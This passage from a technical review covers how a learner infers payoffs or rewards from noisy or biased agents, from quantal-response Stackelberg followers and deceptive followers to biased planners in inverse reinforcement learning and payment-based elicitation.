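Here m and n are the numbers of leader and follower actions, and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. ε is the relative error allowed in each estimated response probability, and ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of any follower action under the commitments the leader uses. The resulting error in the payoffs is of order ε/λ. This error is measured by the "logit distance", which is calculated by removing the best-fitting constant from each row of the table and averaging the absolute errors over all entries.

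Most of the proof concerns estimating the probabilities of rare events. Estimating a probability ρ with relative error ε takes about 1/(ρε²) observations. Taking the logarithm turns this relative error into an absolute error of about ε, and dividing by λ converts it to an error in payoffs. The factor m appears because the leader must repeat the estimation for m commitments, and the log factor is needed for all the estimates to be accurate at once.

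The formula has no terms exponential in m or n, but ρ can be exponentially small in λ. Wu and colleagues say that ρ is of order 1/n for typical boundedly rational followers, and in their random games 1/ρ grew roughly in proportion to n. But ρ could be much smaller if, for example, nine of the follower's ten actions are equally good and the tenth is worse by 1, the largest possible gap. The last column below applies their formula to this example, keeping the payoff error fixed so that ε grows in proportion to λ.

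| λ | Probability of the worst action | Responses needed, compared with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 3.8 times |
| 2 | 1.5% | 1 |
| 4 | 0.2% | 1.8 times |
| 8 | 1 in 27,000 | 25 times |
| 16 | 1 in 80 million | 18,500 times |

Estimates for human subjects range from 4 to 16, so a leader can easily learn the payoffs of some people in that range, but learning those of others is practically impossible. A leader may not care about the exact payoff of an action that the follower takes once in 80 million times, but without that payoff it hasn't recovered the whole table.

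### From payoffs to a good commitment

A small error in estimating the follower's payoffs can sharply reduce the leader's payoff if the follower is perfectly rational. The best commitment is usually at a point where the follower switches responses, like 50–50 in the first game. If the follower's true switching point is 49.9%, it will respond to 50–50 with L, and the leader will get 1.5 instead of 3.5.

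To protect against this, Wu and colleagues define the inducibility gap, σ. For each follower action, they take the largest margin by which a leader's commitment can make that action better for the follower than every other action. The gap is the smallest of these margins. In the first game, L is the follower's best action by 1 when the leader plays U, and R is best by 1 when the leader plays D, so σ = 1.

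If the errors in the payoff table add up to at most ε, and the estimated table has a σ above 5ε, the leader can move its commitment away from the wall. It does this by taking the best commitment according to its estimates and mixing in the commitment that most favours the response it wants, with a weight of 3ε/σ. With ε = 0.01 in the first game, it would mix in D with a weight of 3%, which lowers the probability of U from 50% to 48.5%. The leader would then earn 3.485 instead of 3.5, and a small error would no longer change the follower's response. When the leader's payoffs also run from 0 to 1, its loss is at most 6ε/(σ − 2ε).

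The theorem doesn't apply to the example that motivates the paper, the game with the dominated action, because no commitment there makes j₁ the better choice and σ is therefore −0.1. It also requires very accurate estimates, because ε limits the sum of the errors. In a game with ten actions on each side and ε = 0.05, the average error can be at most 0.0005. With λ = 8, δ = 0.05 and ρ at its highest possible value of 0.1, the formula gives about 50 million responses, ignoring constant factors.

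The proof also assumes that the follower best-responds to the final commitment, even though the leader learned the follower's payoffs from its mistakes. If the follower in the first game keeps erring with λ = 2, the leader earns about 2.5 by playing U 48.5% of the time. It could earn 2.77 by playing U only 6% of the time, because R would then be much more attractive to the follower, who would choose it more reliably.

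Haghtalab and colleagues bound how much a defender loses by relying on estimated payoffs against an attacker that keeps making mistakes. If the estimates are within ε of the attacker's true payoffs, in units where λ = 1, and the defender's own payoffs lie between −1 and 1, then the best strategy under the estimates is at most 8ε worse than the true best. The bound doesn't require an inducibility gap, because a small change in a noisy attacker's payoffs changes its response probabilities only slightly. The proof doesn't use features specific to security games, so the bound should also hold for the general games that Wu and colleagues study.

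### PURE and PURE-Exp

Wu and colleagues call their algorithm PURE because the leader uses only pure strategies. The leader plays each of its m actions many times and counts how often the follower gives each response. It then solves a convex optimisation problem to find the payoff table that makes these counts most likely. With pure strategies, this amounts to applying the log formula from the previous section to each row of the table separately.

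Any m linearly independent commitments would work if the leader knew the follower's exact response probabilities. When the leader has only estimates, using similar commitments can greatly magnify the errors. If a leader with two actions used 50–50 and 51–49, the inverse of X would contain entries of around 50 and would magnify the errors in the log-frequencies by about that much. With pure strategies, X is the identity matrix and doesn't magnify the errors. Pure strategies are also easier to use in practice, because a follower may misjudge the probabilities in a mixed strategy, and an online platform can't keep changing its prices.

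PURE works badly if the follower almost always gives the same response to some leader action. PURE-Exp is a variant for this case:

1. Start with a list of the m pure strategies, and go through it again and again, recording one response each time.
2. If nearly all the responses to a strategy are the same action, discard its counts. Replace it with a mixture that puts half the weight on the original action and half on a randomly drawn mixed strategy.
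3. At the end, fit the payoff table to all the strategies on the list and their counts.

When the leader mixes its actions, the follower's actions may be closer in expected payoff, so the follower makes more mistakes. Mixing can't help with an action that is far worse than another whatever the leader does, because that action will also be far worse under any mixture.

Wu and colleagues tested both algorithms only on simulated followers, because the existing data on human attackers are proprietary and a leader can't interact with a fixed dataset. By default, the games had ten actions on each side and λ = 8, and each result averaged five random games. The leader saw up to 10 million responses. The error fell more slowly when the follower's best response to each leader action beat the alternatives by a wider margin, because the follower then made fewer mistakes.

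With 10 million responses, the error grew almost linearly with the number of leader actions, m. Wu and colleagues take this as confirmation of their theorem, but under the theorem the number of responses needed for a given error is proportional to m, so with a fixed number of responses the error should grow only with the square root of m.

They also compared PURE with learning from 100, 1,000 or 10,000 different strategies, keeping the total number of responses the same. PURE was much more accurate, especially when λ was low. They attribute this to PURE's larger number of responses to each strategy. Another reason may be that random mixtures of ten actions resemble each other more than pure actions do.

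PURE-Exp did better than PURE against more rational followers, but it also got worse as λ rose further, as we would expect if the information comes from mistakes. All the simulated followers obeyed the quantal response formula exactly, and the algorithms knew λ, so these experiments check the algorithms' arithmetic but don't test whether the formula describes people.

### Choosing commitments for their information

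PURE-Exp changes a commitment only after the responses prove uninformative. In *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025), the leader instead chooses each action for the information it is likely to provide. The players choose continuous quantities and minimise costs, which are negative payoffs. The leader knows the form of the follower's cost function, but not its parameters.

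After each response, the leader estimates the parameters by maximum likelihood. It then calculates how much Fisher information each of its possible actions would yield if this estimate were correct, and takes the action that would yield the most. For a quantal follower, this information is λ² times the variance, across the follower's possible responses, of the derivative of the cost with respect to the parameter. When the follower has two actions, this reduces to the λ²p(1 − p) of the previous section.

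With several parameters, the information is a matrix, and the leader has to choose which summary of it to maximise. The sum of the diagonal entries measures the total information. The determinant is better for shrinking the joint confidence region, and the smallest eigenvalue is better for improving the estimate in the direction where it is least precise.

Chen and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true parameters under certain smoothness conditions. They also consider a leader that incurs costs from its actions while it learns, so it must weigh information against cost. When the cost functions are quadratic, its strategy approaches the one it would choose if it knew the follower's costs. In simulations, it converged faster than a leader that didn't explore actively. Like Wu and colleagues, they assume λ is known, so a wrong value would rescale every estimated payoff gap.

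### Is a noisy follower really easier to learn from?

Wu and colleagues contrast their bound with the exponential bounds for perfectly rational followers, but those describe the worst case, and many games need far fewer queries. If either player has a fixed number of actions, the algorithm of Peng and colleagues needs only polynomially many queries. In security games with n targets, it needs on the order of n³·L queries. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) reduced the dependence on n from n³ to almost linear.

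A rational follower can be much easier to learn from than a quantal one. In the first game, the leader can find a best responder's switching point to within 0.001 in 10 queries, because each query halves the interval that contains it. With a quantal follower at λ = 2 and the two pure commitments, the leader would need about 600,000 responses for a standard error of 0.001. To halve the error, the leader needs one more query with the best responder, but four times as many responses with the quantal follower.

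Noise helps more when the leader doesn't know which strategies to test. In the hardest game of Peng and colleagues, the follower gets a very low payoff from its special action whenever the leader plays an action outside the secret half. A noisy follower would therefore choose the special action less often against those actions than against actions in the half. The leader could identify the half by playing each of its actions in turn, instead of testing every possible half. Noise also lets the leader learn the payoffs of dominated actions, which would be impossible if the follower always best-responded to the leader's commitment.

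So the leader has little to gain from a follower's mistakes if it only wants the best commitment against a rational follower in a small or well-structured game. It can gain a lot from them if it wants to learn the whole payoff table, or if the game is large and unstructured.

### Rational followers of several types

A leader may also face a different follower each round. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) considers followers that are perfectly rational but belong to several types with different payoffs. The leader knows neither the payoffs nor how common each type is.

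A leader that sees only the followers' actions can do extremely badly. Bollini and colleagues measure its regret, the total payoff it loses compared with always using the best commitment. If each payoff takes L bits to write down, then for any learning algorithm there is a game in which the regret is of order 2^(2L) after about 2^(2L) rounds. This can happen even with a small, fixed number of actions and types. With 32-bit payoffs, 2^(2L) is about 18 billion billion.

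The proof uses a tiny region of commitments in which all follower types choose the one action that benefits the leader. The followers' behaviour outside this region is the same wherever the region is, so the leader has to search the candidate locations one by one.

Bollini and colleagues have an algorithm whose regret grows only with about the square root of the number of rounds if the leader also finds out each follower's type after the round. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Personnat, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the leader can achieve the same growth rate without finding out the types if it knows every type's payoffs in advance and only needs to learn how common each type is. So the difficulty comes from having to learn unknown payoffs from actions alone.

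To the leader, such a population looks random, much like a single noisy follower. But with a few rational types, the frequency of each action stays constant until the commitment crosses a wall for one of the types, when it jumps. Between jumps, the frequencies don't depend on the size of the payoff gaps, so the leader can't use them to measure those gaps. Random-looking behaviour alone therefore doesn't let the leader avoid the exponential search.

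### Followers that mislead the leader

All these methods assume that the follower doesn't try to influence what the leader learns. Letchford and colleagues suggest imagining a new follower in every round, or one that cares only about the current round. A follower that expects to meet the leader again may prefer to act as if it had different payoffs.

*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which each player has two actions. The leader gets 1 if both play their first action, and otherwise 0. If the follower plays its first action, it gets 1 when the leader plays its second action, and otherwise 0. If the follower plays its second action, it gets α whatever the leader does.

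When α is 0.1, an honest follower plays its first action as long as the leader plays its own first action at most 90% of the time. The leader learns this, commits to 90%, and earns 0.9, while the follower earns 0.1. If the follower instead behaves as if α were 0.99, it plays its first action only when the leader plays its own first action at most 1% of the time. The leader then commits to 1% and earns 0.01, while the follower earns 0.99.

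Birmpas and colleagues show that a follower can always calculate the best payoffs to imitate, or come arbitrarily close, in polynomial time. The leader might notice responses that fit no payoff table, but a follower that consistently imitates one avoids this. The only limit is that the follower can't push the leader below its maximin payoff, which is the most the leader can guarantee itself whatever the follower does. In the example, this is zero.

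Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) found in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* that manipulation in security games normally leads the defender to learn exactly this maximin strategy. The defender could have calculated that strategy without knowing anything about the attacker, so it gains nothing by learning.

Noise doesn't stop a follower from deceiving the leader, because the follower can imitate the frequencies of a quantal response as well as it can imitate best responses. PURE can't detect this. It uses one pure strategy for each leader action, so any set of non-zero frequencies fits some payoff table perfectly. A leader who also tried some mixed strategies could check the responses for consistency, but a careful deceiver would pass that check too.

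The leader can counter this manipulation by committing in advance to a policy for acting on whatever it learns. It designs the policy anticipating which payoffs the follower will choose to imitate in response. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) and Gan and colleagues both take this approach. In tests by Gan and colleagues, it earned the defender significantly more than ignoring the manipulation did.

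Another approach is to make the learning algorithm tolerate some dishonesty. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) treat a follower that looks ahead as a short-sighted one whose responses are only approximately optimal, and design algorithms that still work with those responses.

Deception may also be less of a problem in typical games than in the worst ones. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) finds that a leader who starts without information can learn effectively against a fully informed, strategic follower in most games.

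## Does the argument extend to planning agents and systematic biases?

A follower in a Stackelberg game makes one choice per round, whereas a driver makes a long series of choices, each of which changes what the driver can do next. People often make systematic mistakes in such tasks, such as looking only a short way ahead or expecting things to turn out well. Chan and colleagues studied how these biases affect a learner who tries to infer a person's rewards. In their simulations, many biased agents revealed more about their rewards than a perfectly rational agent did, as long as the learner knew the bias. They had expected the rational agent to be the easiest to learn from.

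### Planning problems

The standard model of planning is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in some state, such as a position on a map. It picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. It wants the largest total reward, but later rewards count for less. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

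To plan, the agent calculates the value V(s) of each state, which is the total discounted reward it can expect from there if it acts well. It starts with a guess and repeatedly applies the Bellman update:

V(s) ← max over actions a of Σ P(s′|s, a)·(r + γ·V(s′))

For each action, the agent adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state, and averages this over the states it might end up in. The highest average becomes its new guess for the value of the current state. As the agent repeats this, the guesses converge on the true values, and the best action in each state is the one with the highest average. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) points out that there is generally only one such action, so a perfect planner always does the same thing in the same state. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each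 action, in every state.

Suppose an agent is one step from a café and four steps from a restaurant, and will eat only once. The learner knows that the restaurant is worth 4 to the agent, and that the café is worth 0, 1, 2 or 3, with equal probability. If γ is 0.99, the restaurant is worth 3.88 from where the agent stands, so the agent goes there whatever the café is worth, and the learner learns nothing about the café's value. To a short-sighted agent with γ = 0.7, the restaurant is worth only 1.37. It goes to the café only if the café is worth 2 or 3, so its choice rules out two of the four possible values.

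### Biases as altered Bellman updates

Chan and colleagues build each bias by changing one part of the Bellman update and leaving the rest alone.

| Bias | Change to the update | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random error (Boltzmann) | An average weighted by exp(λ × value) replaces the maximum | It chooses by quantal response |
| Short horizon | γ is lower, or the agent stops after h updates | It undervalues distant rewards, or ignores any more than h steps away |
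| Hyperbolic discounting | (r + V)/(1 + kV) replaces r + γV | It discounts the near future steeply and the far future only slightly |
| Illusion of control | The agent raises each probability to the power n and rescales | If n is above 1, likely outcomes look more certain than they are |
| Optimism | The agent multiplies each probability by exp(ω·(r + γV)) and rescales | Good outcomes look more likely, or bad ones if ω is negative |
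| Loss aversion ("prospect bias") | log(1 + r) replaces a gain, and −c·log(1 + \|r\|) a loss | Losses weigh more than gains if c is above 1 |
| Focus on peaks ("extremal") | The larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV replaces the sum | It cares about the best moment, not the total |

If an action has an 80% chance of success, an agent with an illusion of control of n = 2 believes that the chance is 94%. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites extensive behavioural research suggesting that hyperbolic discounting describes people better than a constant discount factor does.

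Only the Boltzmann agent is noisy in the ordinary sense. The others take the action that looks best to them, so they behave the same way whenever they are in the same state. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) makes a similar distinction within one model of a human planner, who may confuse one goal with another like it, stop searching for a plan too early, or carry out an action that was never in the plan.

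Behaviour can look random even when the agent makes no error. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually attribute the apparent randomness to factors that the agent can observe but the learner can't.

### Measuring how much behaviour reveals

To compare the agents, Chan and colleagues use mutual information, which measures how much the learner's uncertainty about the reward falls when it sees the agent's policy. If θ stands for the reward function and π for the policy,

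I(θ; π) = H(θ) − H(θ|π)

H is entropy, the average of −ln(probability) over the possibilities. H(θ) is the learner's uncertainty before it sees the policy, and H(θ|π) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. In the café example, the learner starts with four equally likely possibilities, so H(θ) is ln 4, or 1.39. The short-sighted agent's policy leaves two possibilities, with an entropy of ln 2, so it reveals ln 4 − ln 2, or 0.69.

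The figures below compare the agents in this example, assuming that each decides where to eat once, at the start of a trip.

| Agent | Chance of choosing the café if it is worth 0, 1, 2 or 3 | Information from one trip | Information from unlimited trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational (γ = 0.99) | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.7) | 0%, 0%, 100%, 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Boltzmann (γ = 0.99, λ = 1) | 2%, 5%, 13%, 29% | 0.05 | 1.39 |

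After the short-sighted agent's first trip, further trips give the learner no new information. A single trip by the Boltzmann agent is almost uninformative, but that agent goes to the café with a different frequency for each possible value of the café, so the learner can eventually work out the value exactly.

### Two propositions

Chan and colleagues prove that the gap between how much rational and irrational agents' policies reveal about the reward can be as large as possible. For random error, their example has a single state and two actions. One action has a reward of θ, a whole number from 1 to N, and the other has a reward of 0. A rational agent always takes the first action, so its policy reveals nothing about θ. A Boltzmann agent takes it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−λθ)), which is different for every θ, so θ can be worked out exactly from its policy, however large N is.

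The proof reuses the log-odds argument and assumes that the learner sees the exact probabilities. With a limited number of choices, large values of θ are hard to tell apart. If λ is 1, for example, the agent picks the worse action once in 22,000 choices when θ is 10 and once in 60,000 when θ is 11.

The other proposition concerns agents that never randomise. With A actions in each of S states, such an agent has only A^S possible policies, so it can reveal at most S·ln A. In the café example, this limit is ln 2, which the short-sighted agent reaches. Chan and colleagues construct a problem in which some irrational agent always reaches the limit while the rational agent reveals nothing. Suppose there are two states, and in both of them action A has a reward of θ while action B has a reward of 0. If θ can be 1, 2, 3 or 4, a rational agent always takes A. But imagine an agent that behaves like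 this:

| θ | In state 1 | In state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A |
| 2 | A | B |
| 3 | B | A |
| 4 | B | B |

A learner who has this table can read θ off the agent's behaviour. But the agent is using its behaviour as a code for θ, and no known human bias works like this. Chan and colleagues call this kind of irrationality contrived. The proposition shows that rational behaviour isn't always the most informative, but it doesn't establish how often realistic biases make behaviour more informative.

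Even if a rational agent always does the same thing, a learner may need to know its rewards, because copying its behaviour may fail when circumstances change. Chan and colleagues construct a case in which the agent can always get θ for certain, so it behaves the same way whatever θ is. Now suppose the only way to get θ is a gamble that succeeds 2 times in 7 and otherwise loses 1. The gamble is worth taking if θ is 3 but not if it is 2. A Boltzmann agent's earlier behaviour would have shown which value is true, but the rational agent's does not.

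### Why a deterministic bias can help or hurt

Random error reveals payoffs through the frequency of mistakes, but a deterministic bias doesn't. For any agent that never randomises, the possible rewards fall into groups, and the agent behaves identically for all rewards in the same group. A bias moves the boundaries between the groups.

In the café example, the rational agent switches to the café when the café is worth more than 3.88, which is outside the range the learner considers possible. The short-sighted agent switches at 1.37, in the middle of the range. If the café could instead be worth 3, 3.5, 4 or 5, the rational agent's choice would rule out half of the possibilities, while the short-sighted agent would always go to the café and reveal nothing. So short-sightedness helps the learner only when it puts the switching point where the learner is uncertain.

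Many deterministic biases also leave the overall scale of the rewards hidden. Doubling every reward doesn't change the behaviour of a short-sighted agent or one with an illusion of control. But for an optimistic agent, it has the same effect as doubling the optimism, because ω multiplies the rewards. It may also change the behaviour of a loss-averse agent, because the logarithm compresses large rewards more than small ones. As with λ, a learner can use these effects to infer the scale only if it knows the strength of the bias.

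### Simulations in small worlds

Chan and colleagues first tested the biases in 20 randomly generated problems. Each had ten states and two actions, and each action led to one of two random next states. Three of the states gave rewards, and each reward could take one of four values, which made 64 candidate reward functions. The learner knew the agent's exact bias, watched 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour, and updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

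They scored the learner by its log loss, which is −ln of the probability it gives to the true reward function, averaged over many runs. Lower is better, and a learner that saw no data would score ln 64, or 4.16. When the learner has the right model, the log loss equals its remaining uncertainty, so a lower log loss means it learned more from the behaviour.

Given enough steps, every bias except loss aversion was, at some strength, more informative than rational behaviour, and the advantage grew with the number of steps. At 30 steps, the most informative agent was an optimist with ω = 3.16, followed by the illusion-of-control agent with n = 0.1 and the Boltzmann agent with λ = 10. Unlike the propositions, these results don't depend on seeing the whole policy, because the learner saw only short stretches of behaviour.

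These results depend on the strength of the bias. At many strengths, especially extreme ones, the agent was less informative than a rational one. Chan and colleagues picked the best strength for each bias after seeing the results, and their statistical test compares only those strengths with rational behaviour. The test therefore shows that helpful strengths exist in these problems, but not that a typical biased person would be easier to learn from. The value n = 0.1 is also an odd example of an illusion of control. It turns an 80% chance into 53%, so this agent believes it has less control than it does.

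A more structured test used a 5-by-5 grid of slippery ice with a hole and two reward cells. The agent moved in its chosen direction 80% of the time and slipped sideways otherwise. Falling into the hole carried a penalty of 10, and each reward was worth between 0 and 4, which gave 25 candidates. The results closely resembled those of the random problems, and the grid shows where the extra information came from. In some positions next to the hole, a rational agent always moves away from it, whichever reward is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so its direction shows which one it prefers.

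### The driving task

Chan and colleagues then simulated a driver who wants to move into the right-hand lane, where two slower cars are travelling, while keeping up speed. The driver plans a fixed number of steps ahead, takes the first step and plans again. The four possible reward functions differed only in how much the driver cared about speed. A second inference method looked for a single best-fitting reward function.

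| Planning horizon | Log loss | Similarity of estimated to true reward (1 = same direction) | Score when driving by the estimate (1 = best possible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

Without any data, the log loss would be ln 4, or 1.386, so the driver with the longest horizon revealed almost nothing. It always merged between the other two cars. With a horizon of 3 or 5, a driver went off the road to overtake the car in front if it cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged.

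The numbers fit the café example closely. If two of the four reward functions lead to overtaking and two to merging, the remaining uncertainty is 0.693, almost exactly the result for 3 steps. If the split is three to one, it is 0.824, the result for 5 steps. So it seems the learner mostly found out which side of a boundary the driver's concern for speed was on.

The task is more realistic than the grids, but it has only one scene and four candidate rewards. The driver with a horizon of 7 stands in for a rational one, because Chan and colleagues couldn't compute perfect plans here. The second method started its search from the true reward to avoid getting stuck in a poor solution, so its similarity scores don't show that it could have found the reward without starting there. The estimate closest to the true reward didn't produce the best driving.

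### When the learner has the wrong model

These results all assume that the learner knows the agent's bias. Chan and colleagues also tested a learner that treated every agent as a Boltzmann agent with λ = 10. This made inference much worse, and the effect was far larger than the differences in inference between one bias and another. In some cases, the learner would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial beliefs.

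The café example shows how this can happen. Suppose the café is worth 2 and the short-sighted agent goes there. A learner that assumes γ = 0.99 and λ = 10 would consider this trip extremely unlikely, but about 22,000 times more likely if the café were worth 3 than if it were worth 2. After seeing one trip, the learner would be almost certain that the café is worth 3. Its log loss would be about 10, compared with 1.39 if it had seen nothing. Because log loss heavily penalises confident mistakes, a learner can score worse than its initial beliefs and still be roughly right, as it is here.

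Knowing the type of bias often helped a great deal, even when the learner assumed the wrong strength. A learner that mistook one kind of short-sightedness for the other (a low γ or a fixed horizon) also did significantly better than one that assumed Boltzmann errors. This is encouraging, because it is easier to find out that people are short-sighted than to measure how short-sighted they are. But Chan and colleagues add that a learner needs a precise model of the bias to benefit from it.

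*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) used simple simulations to test whether a learner could infer an agent's bias from its behaviour. The approach relied on the strong assumption that the agent has the same bias across many tasks, and Chan and colleagues describe its benefit over assuming Boltzmann errors as very limited. Rawat and Rust mention a more hopeful result by Yao and colleagues, in which a learner could identify both the demonstrators' rewards and their discount factors because their planning horizons differed.

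### Agents that are still learning

A person's behaviour may also depart from the ideal because they don't yet know how the task works. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, describe an agent with two buttons, each of which produces an apple or a banana with equal probability. An agent that understands this has no reason to prefer either button, so its choices reveal nothing about which fruit it likes. But an agent that is still learning will tend to press the same button again after getting the fruit it likes, and switch after getting the other one.

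In a grid world with 25 candidate rewards, a simulated agent that was still learning revealed more than an experienced Boltzmann agent when λ was 2, but less when λ was 10. Assuming the wrong model again made inference much worse. When the learner assumed that a still-learning agent was experienced, or the reverse, it gave the true reward a probability only slightly above the initial 4%, even after 181 demonstrations. The learner's estimates from each new demonstration improved with time, as the agent's behaviour approached that of an experienced one. This supports the common practice of giving people time to learn a task before recording them.

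### Tests with people

Chan and colleagues use simulated agents because an experimenter can't choose a person's biases and doesn't know the person's true rewards. Later researchers have got around the second problem by telling people what to aim for. Their experiments test whether a better model of people improves inference, but not whether biased people reveal more about their rewards than rational people would.

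Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked ten people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's location from their play. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed near-perfect play would misplace the pad. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the players, then gave the learner a series of models that mixed this program with near-perfect play. The closer the model was to the players' behaviour, the smaller the learner's error. Hong and colleagues also prove that a slightly wrong model can lead to a very wrong answer in the worst case, but they found no sign of this in the experiment.

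*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a learner can use a Boltzmann model in place of the true bias if it first estimates λ from the person's behaviour under known rewards. In simulations, estimating λ helped with short-sighted agents and with those that focus on peaks, but the learner often did much worse than one that knew the true bias. It didn't help at all with optimists, although they were the most informative agents in Chan and colleagues' random problems. A learner that uses a Boltzmann model, even a well-tuned one, can therefore miss much of the information in a bias.

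Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people in a grid world with slippery controls, which made it hard to give good demonstrations. Estimating λ for each person gave better results than assuming λ = 1. With so few people, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) models a specific human limit, how far ahead an agent searches, and infers it along with the agent's goals. With simulated agents in a maze, this model predicted 44% of moves correctly, against 20% for a Boltzmann model, though the agents had been built to fit it. With human chess players, it predicted 44.2% of moves, against 43.8% for the best competing model. The search depths it inferred were larger for stronger players and slower games, so they seem to measure something real. But chess players are already known to want to win,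 so the test provides little evidence about inferring unknown rewards.

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, take the rewards as known and infer which objects a driver tends to overlook. They scaled the method up to traffic scenes recorded by Waymo's cars, but with simulated drivers. In a simpler driving world, the learner could estimate a bias about traffic cones more accurately than one about parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that the simulated drivers attended to parked cars despite their bias, so the bias barely affected their behaviour.

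The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer what travellers value in a route, and improved route quality by 16–24%. This shows that reward inference can be useful with real people on a very large scale, but not that the inferred rewards are the travellers' true ones, since a model can produce good routes without getting every trade-off right.

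Chan and colleagues suggest giving people a chosen bias by training them to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) offers some support for this. Participants were trained to compare pieces of behaviour by either total reward or regret, and their answers fitted the model they had learned significantly better than an untrained group's did. But neither model is a bias, and the participants were comparing behaviour rather than demonstrating it. Someone willing to act short-sightedly on request might also be willing to answer questions about their preferences, which could be a simpler way to get the same information.

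## Is it the noise that informs, or variation that could come from elsewhere?

A perfectly rational agent makes no mistakes from which a learner could infer the size of a payoff gap. But if the worse action becomes attractive enough, the agent will switch to it, and the point at which it switches also reveals the gap. So a learner may not need noise if the stakes vary, either on their own or because the learner changes them.

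### Paying the agent to switch

Suppose an agent prefers action A to action B, and the gap Δ between them lies somewhere from 0 to 1. The learner can offer a payment s for taking B. An agent that always best-responds takes B exactly when s is larger than Δ, so each answer shows on which side of s the gap lies. If the learner always offers the midpoint of the remaining range, each answer halves that range. Here is the search for a gap of 0.37:

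| Offer for taking B | Agent takes | The gap lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | B | 0 and 0.5 |
| 0.25 | A | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 0.375 | B | 0.25 and 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | A | 0.3125 and 0.375 |
| 0.3438 | A | 0.3438 and 0.375 |
| 0.3594 | A | 0.3594 and 0.375 |

After six offers, the learner can guess 0.367, the middle of the range, and be wrong by at most 0.008. Nine offers would bring the largest possible error below 0.001. A precision of ε takes about log₂(1/ε) offers, and no method can improve on this rate, because a yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit of information. *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games* (2024) uses the same search for agents with many actions. For each action, it finds the smallest payment that makes the agent choose it, to within about 1/T, using log₂ T offers (rounded up).

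A learner that can't pay a noisy agent learns the same gap far more slowly. With λ = 7.6, one of the earlier estimates for human subjects, the agent would choose A about 94% of the time. The learner would need to see about 12,000 choices to have a 95% chance of estimating the gap to within 0.01. Estimating it to within 0.001 would take 100 times as many, because the number of choices needed grows in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the allowed error.

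Payments also remove two obstacles described in earlier sections. The learner measures the gap in units of payment, so it doesn't need to know λ. It can also learn about actions that the agent would otherwise never take. In Wu and colleagues' game, for example, a best responder would play the dominated action j₁ for a bonus of more than 0.1. Six offers would locate this gap to within 0.01, whereas the learner would need about 730 responses from a follower with λ = 8 to get a standard error of 0.01.

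If the learner can pay the agent, noise only makes learning harder. In the search above, an agent with λ = 7.6 would give the wrong answer to the first offer 27% of the time, and the learner would then search the wrong half. The learner could instead repeat offers close to the switching point, where the Fisher information is λ²/4. This information keeps growing as λ rises, so there is no longer a best level of noise. For a 95% chance of an error below 0.01, the learner would need about 2,700 choices at λ = 7.6 and only about 60 at λ = 50. Without payments, an agent with λ = 50 would take B about once in 100 million choices.

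A learner often can't pay the agent, for example because it has only old records or because the agent is an attacker. The method also assumes that a payment simply adds to an action's payoff, and that the agent responds only to the current offer.

### Noise as a hidden payment

If quantal response comes from misperceived payoffs, the agent takes B when the error in B's favour exceeds the error in A's favour by more than Δ. The difference between the errors has the same effect as the payment s. A noisy agent therefore behaves like a perfect maximiser that is offered a new random payment for B before every choice. If the errors have the Gumbel distribution, these payments have a logistic distribution whose spread is proportional to 1/λ. At λ = 7.6, 5.7% of the payments are larger than Δ = 0.37, so the agent takes B 5.7% of the time.

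So noise can replace an experiment the learner can't run. But it is a poor replacement, because the learner can't choose the offers and most of them are far from the switching point. The learner can't see the offers either, so it has to infer the gap from how often the agent accepts, which requires knowing how the offers are distributed.

The hidden offers can be errors, but they can also come from factors that only the agent observes. For example, a commuter who usually walks might take the bus when it rains. A learner who doesn't know about the weather sees this as noise, while one who does sees a rational person whose stakes change from day to day.

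### Cases that vary in plain sight

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study what a learner can infer when it sees the stakes but can't choose them. In their main example, an emergency-room doctor decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Treating a patient who isn't having one has a cost of c, and failing to treat one who is has a cost of 1 − c. (One can rescale any costs to this form, as long as right decisions are better than wrong ones.)

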